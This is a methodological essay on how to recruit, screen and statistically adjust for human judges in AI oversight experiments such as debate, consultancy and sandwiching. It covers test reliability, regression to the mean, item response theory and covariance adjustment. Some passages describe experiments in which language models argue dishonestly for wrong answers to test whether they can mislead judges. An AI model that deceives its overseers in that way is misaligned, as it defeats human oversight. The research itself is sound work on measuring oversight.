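Recchia and colleagues ran two studies and recruited differently for each. For the first, they recruited 192 Prolific workers with approval rates of at least 97 percent and replaced anyone who failed time and comprehension checks. Half the workers read AI-written arguments for both answers before questioning the model. Reading the arguments did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, although they did better on questions the model got wrong.

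The researchers suspected that some Prolific workers had not been committed enough, so for the second study they hired 106 English-speaking freelancers in the United Kingdom through Upwork. Each freelancer had already completed a miniature version of the task, and the lead researcher or a project manager had judged them to be on time, committed and co-operative. The freelancers did not have to reach a minimum accuracy.

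This rule suited the work, because an unreliable participant would have been expensive and one who quit would have left a gap in the data. Each participant answered 48 questions over several weeks and spent about 20 minutes researching each one online while recording their screen. They were paid $17.50 a question, or $840 in total. Even with this screening, only 67 of a planned 70 people finished the first wave, so the researchers enlarged the second wave from 36 to 39.

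The researchers also allowed participants to send a substitute, and at least one did, so the judge in that case was not the person who had completed the miniature task. Freelance contracts may routinely permit substitution, so researchers who screen freelancers need to decide whether the person who passes the screening must also do the judging.

All 106 judges saw an AI system's answer to each question, and about half also received a list of AI-generated suggestions for what to research. Judges were right 73 percent of the time with the suggestions and 74 percent without them. The researchers chose the sample size to give a 90 percent chance of detecting an improvement of about 8 percentage points, so they could well have missed a small benefit, but the result makes a large one unlikely.

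The scores varied little, with a standard deviation (the typical distance of a judge's score from the average) of 4 points without the suggestions and 6 points with them. The AI system was right on 75 percent of the questions, and most judges probably accepted its answer most of the time. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73 percent, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. The best two scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106, and the worst two scored 50 and 58 percent.

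Ten people are a small sample, and the researchers did not assign them at random. But if the pattern is real, the scores of more and less skilled judges differ much less when they see the AI system's answer. Screening on unaided accuracy would then change the average score in the main experiment less than the test results suggest.

Researchers at Google DeepMind screened mainly for understanding. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked Prolific workers to check sentences from a chatbot's answers for factual errors. The workers came from a pool filtered for general competency but not for fact-checking skill. A separate group of raters trained in fact-checking supplied the correct answers.

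Before the task, every participant took a short tutorial. It explained the work and the pay, encouraged people to check fewer sentences more carefully, and described the harm that false AI statements can do, which the researchers hoped would motivate them. Participants then took a reading-comprehension quiz, with feedback after each answer, and had to get every question right to continue. Those who would receive AI help then read a warning that the assistant made mistakes. People who returned for another session of the same experiment did not repeat the tutorial.

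This quiz teaches as well as tests, like the jurors' quiz that Nguyen and colleagues used. It makes sure participants have read the rules, but passing it is little evidence of whether they can tell a reliable website from an unreliable one.

Jain and colleagues selected sentences rather than skilled judges. In the first wave, 475 people checked 1,918 sentences without help. They were right 75.1 percent of the time, compared with 87.7 percent for the researchers' AI fact-checker. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, a majority vote of the raters was right 71.3 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for the AI. A system that sent only these sentences to people would therefore benefit somewhat, even though the raters were less accurate than the AI overall.

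The next wave compared nine kinds of AI help with no help, using about 72 people in each of the ten conditions. The researchers spread the practised raters from the first wave evenly across the conditions. On the 280 difficult sentences, unaided raters averaged 67.3 percent. Raters who saw the assistant's search results and selected quotations, but not its conclusions, averaged 73.3 percent. No other kind of help produced a significant improvement.

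By a later wave, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1 to 82.7 percent, and the search results and quotations no longer helped. Jain and colleagues attribute the rise to practice, but some of it could have come from weaker raters dropping out. Either way, pretest scores from the first wave would have been a poor measure of the raters' skill in the later one.

Paying for accuracy did not remove the need to select judges in this study. The researchers offered some participants a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they completed at least six ratings and got 80 percent right. Unaided accuracy on the difficult sentences was 68.9 percent with the bonus and 67.3 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that lack of effort was not the main reason for the errors, though a larger or more certain reward might have had more effect.

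### What a comparison of the studies can show

| Study | Source of judges | Numbers at each stage | How the researchers selected | Correct answers used to select | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues | Upwork, worldwide | 144 applied, 56 rated strong hires, 32 piloted, 16 kept | Writing and work experience, then pilot accuracy | Yes | No benefit from debate |
| Khan and colleagues | Pareto, by referral | 30 trained and tested, 21 kept | Agreement between judges and quality of explanations | No | 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy |
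| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Prolific | 192, after replacing exclusions | Approval rate, time spent, comprehension | Only for comprehension questions | No overall benefit from arguments for both answers |
| Recchia and colleagues, second study | Upwork, United Kingdom | 106 who had done a miniature task | Timeliness, commitment, co-operation | No | 73% with research suggestions, 74% without |
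| Jain and colleagues | Prolific | 475 in the first wave, then about 72 per condition | General competency, comprehension quiz | Only for the quiz | Quotations raised accuracy on hard sentences from 67% to 73%, but not after practice |

These studies differ in too many ways for their outcomes to show what screening did. In the first two rows, debate worked with judges chosen by agreement and not with judges chosen by accuracy, but other differences could explain this. The judges that Parrish and colleagues selected could open the story, so they had less need of arguments. The control condition in that study was the same task without the arguments, whereas Khan and colleagues compared debate with a consultant who was wrong half the time. People wrote the arguments in the study by Parrish and colleagues, while Khan and colleagues used language models to write them and software to mark which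 quotations really came from the story.

The remaining rows do not settle the matter. Jain and colleagues tested a form of debate in which raters saw the AI system's arguments for and against a sentence's accuracy side by side. These lightly screened raters scored 64.9 percent, slightly but not significantly below unaided raters. Poor judging may explain the result, but Jain and colleagues suggest other possible reasons. They had not trained the system to argue both sides, and the two arguments together made a very long text.

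To isolate the effect of screening, researchers would have to give the same task to people who passed and people who failed, then compare how much the protocol helped each group. None of these teams reports such a comparison. The 16 people rejected by Parrish and colleagues and the 9 rejected by Khan and colleagues took no part in the final experiments. Parrish and colleagues have some relevant data, because all 32 of their pilot judges answered questions with and without arguments, but they do not report whether the arguments affected the rejected half differently.

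### Screening for lack of knowledge

The rules so far exclude people who might judge badly. A sandwiching experiment may also need to exclude people who know too much, as Bowman and colleagues did when they left out the best judge in each group.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations from that experiment and found a sign that judges' own knowledge had affected the results. On the exam questions, judges were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the AI system. This is consistent with judges answering from memory when they knew the answer and accepting the AI system's answer when they didn't. With that strategy, a person and a model that know different things can do better together than either would alone, even if the person never catches the model in a mistake. The benefit would shrink as models learned more. The pattern isn't proof, because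 people also tend to ask more about hard questions, which produce more errors.

Researchers can often keep judges from knowing the material without screening them. Khan and colleagues hid the story from their judges and chose science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, that the judges were unlikely to have read. They also used each story only once with human judges, since a judge who had seen an earlier debate about it would know part of the plot. This left only 200 usable questions. Reusing experienced judges reduces recruitment, but each round uses up questions because the same judges can't be given them again.

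Hiding a text from judges deprives them of facts but doesn't reduce their ability to reason. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment did not cover the case where an AI system exceeds its overseers in reasoning or other skills, as future systems may.

Experimenters can also choose obscure subjects. Recchia and colleagues used contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language based on formal logic. In their first study, participants were right 55 percent of the time before consulting the AI system, only slightly better than guessing. In the second study, the researchers asked participants about their medical and legal experience and their knowledge of artificial languages, and included the answers as covariates instead of excluding people. None of these covariates predicted how much probability judges put on the correct answer.

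But people who start out ignorant may learn during the experiment. The second study allowed online research, and the ten people without AI help reached 73 percent with that alone. A screening test for lack of knowledge measures only what judges know when they arrive, so it is a poor guide to what they will know after 20 minutes with a search engine.

In 2024 a group at New York University tried to create a larger gap by hiring judges with no programming experience. The judges saw a short program, an input, and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the program would produce. They could use a search engine and read arguments from language models, in either a debate or a consultancy.

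Five non-programmers took part in each of two pilots, and each judged two debates and two consultancies. The researchers hired them through Pareto, and they had already worked on the experiments by Khan and colleagues. That work had given them a lot of practice at judging AI arguments, which made them easy to instruct but unusual as novices.

The group dropped the project in this form after the pilots. The language models of the time could not argue convincingly for a wrong output on easy programs, and both the honest and the dishonest models made too many mistakes on harder ones. A consultant who knows far more than the judge should be able to deceive the judge, but judges in the consultancies were right so often that the group considered the test invalid and did not count the result against debate.

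Excluding programmers gave the group judges who could not check a program from experience, but it did not ensure that the AI system could exploit their ignorance. The judges' high accuracy in consultancy suggested that it could not, though ten consultancies per pilot gave only rough evidence. The pilots also had no unaided condition, so they could not show how often the judges would have picked the right output without help. Having judges answer a few questions alone before the first debate would have tested whether people with no programming experience really could not follow the programs.

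## How much a short test reveals about a judge

A judge's score on a short test depends on luck as well as skill. A judge's *true accuracy* is the share of questions they would get right if they answered an unlimited number of the same kind. Ten questions give only a rough estimate of true accuracy, but several screening tests have about that many and require a score of at least 80 percent.

### Pass rates on ten questions

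Suppose a candidate with a true accuracy of 70 percent takes a ten-question test and needs at least eight correct answers to pass. If the questions come at random from a large bank and one answer doesn't affect the next, the number of correct answers follows the *binomial distribution*. The probability of exactly eight correct answers is 45 × 0.7⁸ × 0.3², or 0.233, because there are 45 ways to choose which eight the candidate gets right. The probability of nine is 10 × 0.7⁹ × 0.3, or 0.121, and the probability of ten is 0.7¹⁰, or 0.028. Adding these gives the candidate about a 38 percent chance of passing. For a candidate with a true accuracy of 90 percent, the chance of passing is 0.194 + 0.387 + 0.349, or about 93 percent.

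The table compares this test with one of 24 questions and a cut-off of 19, which is almost the same percentage.

| True accuracy | Chance of scoring 8 of 10 | Chance of scoring 19 of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 60% | 17% | 4% |
| 70% | 38% | 23% |
| 80% | 68% | 66% |
| 90% | 93% | 97% |

The longer test screens out more weak candidates but barely changes the odds of passing for those near the cut-off. The top row covers people who guess on two-choice questions. If 200 of them answered an open call, about eleven would pass the shorter test.

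Allowing several attempts makes a screening test much weaker. *Exploring Microtask Crowdsourcing as a Means of Fault Localization* (Adriano and van der Hoek, 2016) describes a debugging experiment on Mechanical Turk that used four versions of a programming test to keep the answers from becoming known. Each worker could try each version once. Four attempts at the ten-question test above would raise the 70 percent candidate's chance of passing from 38 to 85 percent.

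### Reliability in an example population

How much a researcher should trust a score also depends on who applies. Suppose candidates' true accuracy follows a Beta(14, 6) distribution, a single-peaked curve between 0 and 1. Its mean is 14/(14 + 6), or 0.70, and its variance is (14 × 6)/(20² × 21), or 0.01. The standard deviation is therefore 0.10, and roughly two thirds of candidates have a true accuracy between 60 and 80 percent. These numbers are invented but plausible, since the ten people who worked without AI answers in the second study by Recchia and colleagues had a similar average and spread, though some of that spread was luck.

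*Reliability* is the share of the variance in test scores that comes from real differences in skill. For a judge with true accuracy p who answers n questions, luck contributes a variance of p(1 − p)/n. The average of p(1 − p) across the pool is the mean of p minus the mean of p², which is 0.70 − 0.50, or 0.20. Real differences contribute 0.01, so the reliability is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.20/n) = n / (n + 20)

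A ten-question test therefore has a reliability of 0.33, which means that two thirds of the variance in its scores is luck. A 24-question test has a reliability of 0.55. A reliability of 0.80 would take 80 questions, or four hours at three minutes each.

The 20 in the formula is the sum of 14 and 6, and it would be larger in a pool whose judges differ less in skill. If the mean stayed at 0.70 but the standard deviation fell to 0.05, the formula would be n/(n + 83), and the reliability of the ten-question test would drop to 0.11. A researcher who hires from a vendor's vetted pool may therefore learn much less from a test than one who gives the same test to applicants from an open call.

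In the example population, 42 percent of candidates pass the ten-question test. Those who pass have an average true accuracy of 75 percent, compared with 66 percent for those who fail. Admitting only those who pass excludes more than half the pool and raises average accuracy by 5 points.

### Why high scorers fall back

A judge who scores 22 of 24, or 92 percent, probably has a true accuracy well below 92 percent. Few people in the example population are that good, while many have a true accuracy around 80 percent, and some of them will have had a lucky day. The best estimate moves the score towards the population mean, keeping only the share of the difference that the reliability justifies:

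0.70 + 0.55 × (0.92 − 0.70) = 0.82

Adding 14 correct and 6 incorrect answers to the judge's record gives the same result, since (22 + 14)/(24 + 20) is also 0.82. The estimate is uncertain, and a true accuracy anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.9 would be unsurprising. For low scorers, the estimate is higher than the test score. A judge who gets 12 of 24 right, or 0.50, has an expected true accuracy of 0.59.

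This is *regression to the mean*, and it affects any group chosen for high scores. Candidates who pass the ten-question test average 86 percent on it, but they will average 75 percent on new questions of equal difficulty. A researcher who expected 86 percent might blame the drop on fatigue or harder questions, but the judges were never that accurate.

Regression to the mean can also make a protocol appear to help weak judges most. *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring and colleagues, 2024) studied 140 radiologists who estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. When the study used the same cases to measure each radiologist's unaided error and improvement, less accurate radiologists seemed to gain more. Each extra point of unaided error was associated with 0.357 points more improvement,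 which was highly significant.

Much of that relationship arose because the same unaided cases were used to measure both skill and improvement, so a radiologist who happened to do badly on them looked both unskilled and much improved afterwards. When Yu and colleagues used separate cases for the two measures, the relationship was no longer statistically significant. An oversight study of whether weak judges benefit more from debate likewise needs one set of answers to classify judges as weak and another to serve as the baseline for their gains.

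### Predicting accuracy in the main task

*Predictive validity* is how well a test predicts performance in the main task, usually expressed as a correlation. Luck limits this correlation even if the test measures exactly the right skill. In the example population, the highest correlation to expect is the square root of the product of the test's reliability and the main-task score's reliability. A 40-question main task has a reliability of 0.67, so the highest correlation to expect with main-task accuracy is about 0.47 for a ten-question test and about 0.60 for a 24-question test.

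Some of the strongest evidence for short tests comes from forecasting. In *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests*, Merkle, Petrov and colleagues (2024) gave 170 people recruited on Facebook a battery of reasoning and numeracy tests and had them forecast 15 quantities, such as economic figures. The full battery took about 103 minutes, and its average score had a correlation of 0.70 with forecasting accuracy. For a 17-minute selection of the tests, the correlation was 0.61. (The published figures are negative because they use a measure of error.) In a second study with 1,194 people and 36 forecasts, the correlation for the full battery was about 0.67.

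*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports a still better result from a one-hour test, which explained 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.87. But the test includes real forecasting questions, so it is partly a sample of the work. Forecasting also depends heavily on handling numbers and probabilities, which the other parts of such tests measure directly. Oversight researchers have much less evidence of this kind, and the best test that Recchia and colleagues gave their judges had a correlation of only 0.25 with accuracy.

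Adriano and van der Hoek used a true qualification test, in which workers had to answer three of five programming questions correctly before they could look for faults in Java code. Among those who qualified, the correlation between test score and later correct answers was 0.13. This is Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that tends to be smaller than the ordinary kind, and it corresponds to an ordinary correlation of roughly 0.2.

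The low figure is partly due to *range restriction*. Everyone who qualified had scored three, four or five, so the researchers had no main-task results for people who scored zero, one or two. Removing the bottom of the range weakens a correlation even when the test itself is unchanged. In the example population, the ten-question test correlates at 0.47 with accuracy on a 40-question main task if everyone takes part, but at only 0.23 among those who score at least eight on the test.

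The debugging results were also noisy because the 497 workers gave only about five answers each, 2,580 in total. In the example population, five test questions and five main-task answers would correlate at only 0.20 even if nobody failed. The coefficient is therefore weak evidence of how well the test separated competent programmers from the other applicants. The test still separated workers better than their occupations did. The largest effect size for a difference between test scores was 0.19, compared with 0.16 for a difference between professions.

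Researchers rarely have main-task results from candidates who failed, because the test was meant to turn them away. In *Microtask crowdsourcing for disease mention annotation in PubMed abstracts* (2014), 346 people took a qualification test, and the 145 who passed marked disease names in medical abstracts. Their accuracy still varied widely. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed names and false ones, they averaged 0.764 with a standard deviation of 0.130. Among workers who completed more than ten abstracts, the average was almost the same but the standard deviation was 0.078. Some of the original variation was therefore probably chance in scores based on few abstracts, although weaker workers may also have stopped early.

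The percentage of people a test classifies correctly is even harder to interpret. *Knowing Your Annotator* (2023) reports that two short tests identified reliable annotators of emotion with 80 percent accuracy in a pilot. If 80 percent of the annotators were reliable, accepting everyone would have been just as accurate.

Once people have started work, their record can replace the initial test. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* found that psychological tests were useful when researchers had few past forecasts from a person, but past performance became the better predictor as results accumulated. In *Boosting wisdom of the crowd for medical image annotation*, Hasan, Duhaime and Trueblood (2024) analysed a project that collected this record as people worked. Participants classified images of skin lesions into seven types, and the app had answers for three quarters of the images, which it used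 for scoring and feedback. Participants did not know in advance which images these were.

Among the 109 people with 100 to 500 scored decisions, average accuracy was 49 percent on the scored images and 47 percent on the rest. Among the 26 people with 1,000 to 3,000 scored decisions, the averages were 71 and 65 percent. The two measures agree fairly well, but averages over many people don't show how much luck affected each person's score. The feedback also taught participants the task.

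### Taking account of difficulty

A simple count of correct answers gives a hard question the same value as an easy one. *Item response theory*, a statistical approach common in educational testing, estimates the ability of each person together with the properties of each question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is:

1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β)))

Here θ is the person's ability and β is the question's difficulty, measured on the same scale. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. That chance is 73 percent if their ability is one unit higher and 27 percent if it is one unit lower.

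*Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (2026) applies the Rasch model and two extensions of it to people who label data. One extension gives each question a *discrimination* value, which determines how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. The other adds a floor for guessing, which would be about 0.5 on a two-choice question.

When everyone answers the same questions, the Rasch model ranks people in the same order as their number of correct answers. Difficulty matters when candidates receive different questions from a bank, because eight correct answers on a hard set indicate more ability than eight on an easy set. A model that also lets questions differ in discrimination gives more weight to those that best separate strong candidates from weak ones.

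Item response theory also helps researchers choose questions. Under the Rasch model, a question provides the most information about people who have an even chance of getting it right. For a candidate with an ability of 2, a question of difficulty 2 is more than five times as informative as one of difficulty −1, which the candidate would almost certainly answer correctly. Most of the tests in the battery Merkle and colleagues used revealed more about weak performers than strong ones, and such tests are better for excluding the weakest candidates than for finding the best.

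The harder cattle-image test in the experiment by Morinaga and colleagues may have selected better workers partly because guessers were less likely to pass it. Someone guessing at random would pass the yes-or-no test about 5 percent of the time, but pass the harder test, which effectively had five options per image, only 0.5 percent of the time.

Adaptive tests use these models to choose each question based on the answers so far. Merkle and colleagues simulated an adaptive procedure that chose whole cognitive tests instead of single questions. It usually chose similar tests for everyone, so they suggested that a fixed order might be enough. Another 30 minutes of testing raised the correlation with forecasting accuracy from about 0.60 to 0.67.

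However, researchers must estimate the properties of the questions beforehand, and Merkle and colleagues considered even 170 people a small sample for this. An oversight study with 20 judges would therefore need data from earlier studies. If the correct answers are also unknown, researchers have to infer ability from how people agree. They must then assume that raters are not systematically wrong, and *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (2024) adds an explicit constraint to exclude raters who are.

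### Experience without usable skill

Experience with a task does not guarantee skill at it. In an *A/B test*, a company randomly shows visitors one of two versions of a web page and measures which version leads to more sales or sign-ups. Dooskin (2026), in *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, asked fifteen practitioners with at least two years' experience of running A/B tests to predict the winners from screenshots. Each saw 50 pairs from real tests, all with statistically significant results. The original page had won in half of the tests and the new version in the other half.

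The practitioners were right 48.5 percent of the time, no better than guessing. They were right on 49.3 percent of the predictions they felt confident about, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50 pairs. Yet their chance-corrected agreement with one another was 0.53. A method that infers ability from agreement would have rated them as competent, and all of them would have met a requirement of two years' experience.

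Dooskin works for Squoosh, a company that sells AI predictions of such tests and benefits if human experts look bad. Dooskin describes the result as exploratory. With only 50 pairs, the study could also have missed a small amount of skill among the practitioners. But the result fits an earlier survey that Dooskin cites, in which more than 200 practitioners correctly predicted an average of 2.3 out of 8 A/B tests.

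One explanation is that experience taught the practitioners the same mistaken ideas about what makes a page successful. Another is that a screenshot doesn't contain enough information to predict the result. In that case no screening test could find good judges, because there would be no differences in skill to measure. Reliability would be zero however long the test was, but about one candidate in 18 would still score at least eight out of ten by luck and appear skilled. Researchers should therefore check that at least some people can beat chance on new questions before they use a task for screening.

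### Unaided skill and skill with AI help

Most pretests measure how well judges perform alone, whereas the main task measures how well they perform with an AI system's help. If help raised everyone's accuracy by the same amount, the pretest would predict aided accuracy about as well as unaided accuracy. It predicts aided accuracy less well if the benefit depends on something else, such as recognising when the AI system is wrong.

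In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2025) had 667 people solve reasoning problems alone and with a chatbot. They used an item response model to estimate two abilities for each person, one for working alone and one for working with AI. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) cites the statistical evidence that these abilities are distinct, a difference in predictive fit about five times its standard error. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with the chatbot, but not alone.

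Riedl and Weidmann found that people with high ability still did best overall, although those with lower ability gained most from the chatbot. In their setting, a test of unaided skill would therefore have some predictive value, but it would not measure part of what makes someone good at using AI.

Researchers should distinguish between a judge's gain from AI help and the judge's final performance. Among the radiologists, neither unaided skill nor years of experience reliably predicted how much a person gained from AI predictions. But gains ranged only from −1.3 to 1.4 points on a 100-point error scale, while average unaided error ranged from about 6 to 14 points. So the radiologists who were more accurate alone probably remained more accurate with help, and a test of unaided skill could still have identified them.

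Other medical studies find larger gains for less experienced readers. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* reports this pattern across several kinds of clinician. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found similar evidence in several papers, but reports that many of the groups it compared contained only one reader. If weaker readers do catch up, an unaided test will predict aided scores less well.

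Aided scores can also reflect trust in the AI more than skill. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people with no tutoring experience judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. The best AI system was right 88 percent of the time. People without experience followed its advice more consistently and became more accurate, while experienced tutors often overrode correct suggestions. In consultancy, a judge who followed advice as willingly would usually do no better than guessing.

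*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports results for 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of help that showed people the model's outputs raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the difference was 5.3 points and not statistically significant. Overseers are most useful on the questions the model gets wrong, but an unaided pretest can't directly measure how well they reject wrong AI answers, because it doesn't show them any. A pretest that included both correct and incorrect AI answers would measure this skill more directly, but it would also give candidates practice at the main task.

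## Using a pretest score to make the estimate more precise

*Analysis of covariance* (ANCOVA) uses a pretest score to correct for chance differences in skill between two randomly assigned groups of judges. This can help even if the pretest predicts accuracy only moderately well.

### From two averages to an adjusted estimate

Without a pretest, researchers subtract the control group's average accuracy from the debate group's. They get the same number if they fit this regression by least squares:

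Y = a + τT + error

Y is a judge's final accuracy, and T is 1 for judges in the debate condition and 0 for the others. The fitted value of a is the control average, and the fitted value of τ is the difference between the averages. Covariance analysis adds the pretest score X:

Y = a + τT + βX + error

The slope β is the number of points of final accuracy that go with each extra point on the pretest among judges in the same condition. The estimated effect becomes:

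(difference in final averages) − β × (difference in pretest averages)

In the example population with 24 questions in each phase, β is about 0.55. It is less than 1 because high pretest scores are partly due to luck. Suppose the control judges average 71 percent on the pretest and 70 percent in the main task, while the debate judges average 69 percent and then 76 percent. The raw difference in final accuracy is 6 points. But the debate judges scored 2 points lower on the pretest, which predicts that their final accuracy would be 0.55 × 2, or 1.1 points, lower, so the adjusted estimate is 7.1 points.

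The gain in precision follows from a short calculation. For some slope b, subtract b(X − X̄) from each judge's final score, where X̄ is the average pretest score. The variance of the corrected scores within a condition is:

σ_Y² − 2bσ_XY + b²σ_X²

Here σ_Y² and σ_X² are the variances of the final and pretest scores, and σ_XY is their covariance. Setting b to zero gives the plain comparison. The variance is smallest when b = σ_XY/σ_X², which is the slope that least squares estimates. Since the correlation ρ between the two scores is σ_XY/(σ_Xσ_Y), the smallest variance is:

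σ_Y²(1 − ρ²)

The estimated effect is a difference between averages of these corrected scores, so its variance also falls by the factor 1 − ρ².

With 100 judges per condition, the final scores in the example population have a variance of 0.01 + 0.20/24, or 0.0183. The unadjusted estimate has a variance of 2 × 0.0183/100, which gives a standard error of 1.9 percentage points. The pretest and final scores measure the same skill with the same amount of luck, so their correlation ρ equals the reliability of 0.55. Adjusting for the pretest therefore reduces the estimate's variance by about 30 percent and its standard error to 1.6 points. The smallest effect the study has an 80 percent chance of detecting falls from about 5.4 to 4.5 points. Without a pretest, the researchers would need about 142 judges per condition to get the same precision.

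An unreliable test lowers ρ, which reduces the benefit. A ten-question pretest has a correlation of 0.43 with the final score and reduces the variance by about 18 percent. Knowing each judge's skill perfectly would reduce it by at most about 55 percent, because the rest of the variance is luck in the main task. The numeracy test that Recchia and colleagues gave their judges had a correlation of 0.25, so it would reduce the variance by about 6 percent.

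These figures assume that debate raises every judge's accuracy by the same amount. If debate draws on somewhat different abilities, the pretest will predict accuracy less well in the debate condition. For example, if judges' true accuracy with debate correlates at only 0.7 with their true accuracy without it, and the spread of skill stays the same, the reduction in variance drops from 30 percent to a little over 21 percent.

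The figures also assume that all questions are equally difficult. Unequal difficulty matters little if each judge's questions are drawn at random from a large bank, because getting an easy set is then also a matter of luck. If all judges answer the same questions, luck matters less than the formula implies, but the result may not hold for other questions.

A more serious problem arises when judges mostly accept the AI system's answers. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, the scores of judges who saw only the AI system's answers had a standard deviation of just 4 points. Chance alone would have produced about 6 if the judges had been right or wrong independently of each other, but they saw the same answers and tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. This left almost no differences between judges that a pretest of unaided skill could have predicted.

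### Freedman's objections and Lin's answer

The derivation assumed that both conditions follow straight lines with the same slope. In 2008 the statistician David Freedman published two papers on what happens when that assumption is false. He wrote that "randomization does not justify the assumptions behind the OLS [ordinary least squares] model". He objected that adjustment can make the estimate less precise even in a large sample, that the usual formula can give the wrong standard error, and that the adjusted estimate is slightly biased in small samples.

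Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, showed that these problems are either minor or easy to fix in large samples. He began by comparing experiments to survey sampling. A botanist who wants the average area of a plant's leaves can weigh all of them quickly but has time to measure the area of only a few. If the measured leaves are lighter than average, the botanist should raise the estimate of average area. This helps as long as weight predicts area to some extent, even if the two aren't exactly proportional. In an experiment, the pretest score corresponds to leaf weight. Researchers have a pretest score for every judge, but they observe accuracy with debate only for judges in the debate condition.

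The comparison suggests fitting a separate line in each condition, whereas Fisher's method fits the same slope in both. Lin illustrates the difference with a covariate whose slope is 10 in one condition and 2 in the other. With equal groups, the shared slope is about 6, which corrects one group's average too little and the other's too much, and the two errors cancel. But if nine tenths of participants are in the group with the steeper slope, and that group's covariate average is one unit below the overall average, the right correction adds 28 to the estimated effect, while the shared slope of about 9.2 adds 92.

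Researchers can fit both lines at once with a single regression:

Y = a + τT + βX + γT(X − X̄) + error

The term with γ is an *interaction*, which allows the slope to differ between conditions. Subtracting the average pretest score, or *centring*, makes τ the effect averaged over all the judges. Without centring, τ would be the effect for a hypothetical judge who scored zero on the pretest. For example, if the average pretest score is 70, debate helps the average judge by 8 points, and the benefit grows by 0.2 points for each pretest point, the uncentred τ would be −6 points.

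In large samples, Lin's regression is at least as precise as the unadjusted comparison, even when the lines fit the data poorly. He tested this on 1,000 simulated people whose covariate predicted the treatment effect much better than it predicted the outcome. With three quarters of them in one group, the unadjusted comparison had a standard error of 0.093. Fisher's method raised it to 0.171, and Lin's regression lowered it to 0.080. With equal groups, both methods lowered the standard error from about 0.052 to 0.046.

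Either method is therefore safe for a large enough experiment with two equal groups. With more than two conditions, equal groups are not enough, because data from a third condition can distort the shared slope used to compare the other two. A study like Jain and colleagues', with nine kinds of AI help and an unaided group, would need a separate slope for each condition.

To correct the standard errors, Lin recommends *robust standard errors*, also called sandwich or Huber–White standard errors. The conventional formula assumes that scores scatter equally widely all along the line, while the robust version uses the observed scatter. Lin's proof treats the judges in the study as the whole population of interest, but researchers usually want to learn about a larger pool. Bai, Shaikh and Tabord-Meehan (2025), in *A Primer on the Analysis of Randomized Experiments*, explain that a standard error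 designed for a sample from a large pool usually also works for the people in the study, and if anything overstates the uncertainty about them. The exact standard error for those people depends on how much the effect varies from person to person, which nobody can observe when each person works in only one condition.

The benefit can be modest, as Lin's empirical example shows. He reanalysed data on 157 men from an experiment at a Canadian university that offered students money for good grades, adjusting for the men's high-school grades. Adjusting with the interaction changed the estimated effect on the four-point grade scale from −0.036 to −0.081 and reduced the standard error from 0.158 to 0.146, which cut the variance by about 15 percent. Lin cites a review of eight social experiments in which covariates explained more than 30 percent of the variance only when they included an earlier measurement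 of the outcome, and then only for achievement tests and medical costs. An oversight pretest is an earlier measurement of the outcome, but the 30 percent in the example population is still optimistic compared with the review's results.

### What remains in small studies

Lin's guarantees apply when each group is large and has many more people than the regression has covariates. Many oversight studies have only ten or twenty judges, and estimating the slope from so few people adds error. If scores follow a bell curve and the slope is the same in both groups, this error multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/(N − 4), where N is the total number of judges. With ten judges, a pretest reduces the variance only if its correlation with the final score exceeds 0.38. The threshold is 0.24 with 20 judges and 0.07 with 200. Fitting a second slope adds more error, so a small study with groups of equal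 size is usually better off without the interaction.

The small-sample bias that Freedman identified is less of a worry. It depends on whether the effect differs between judges near the average and judges far from it. Suppose debate helps average judges by 12 points, helps those one standard deviation away in either direction by 8, and harms those two standard deviations away by 4. In a study of 20 such judges, the bias would be about 0.4 points by Lin's approximation, and the standard error would be about 5 points. Researchers can also remove the bias by fixing the slope beforehand, for example at an estimate from a pilot study with other judges.

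Robust standard errors can be much too small in small studies, particularly when one judge has an extreme pretest score. Researchers can use corrected versions, HC2 and HC3, which give more weight to the errors of unusual judges. Lin checked four versions by randomly reassigning the 157 students 250,000 times. With each version, between 94.4 and 95.1 percent of the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true effect. This result is reassuring for studies of about that size but provides little evidence about a panel of ten judges.

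A small study also shouldn't adjust for everything the researchers know about its judges. In *Regression Adjustment in Randomized Controlled Trials with Many Covariates*, Chiang, Matsushita and Otsu (2023) consider Freedman's objections fully resolved when there are few covariates, but show that the bias from adjustment can become important again when there are many relative to the sample size. They remove this bias by predicting each person's outcome from slopes estimated without that person's data. A team with 20 judges can avoid the problem more simply by adjusting for one good pretest and leaving out age, degree and approval rate.

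Choosing the covariate before seeing the results also prevents researchers from trying several and reporting whichever makes the effect look largest. Lin considers this risk the best reason to follow Freedman's advice to present the unadjusted result first, since a plain difference between averages involves no choice of covariate.

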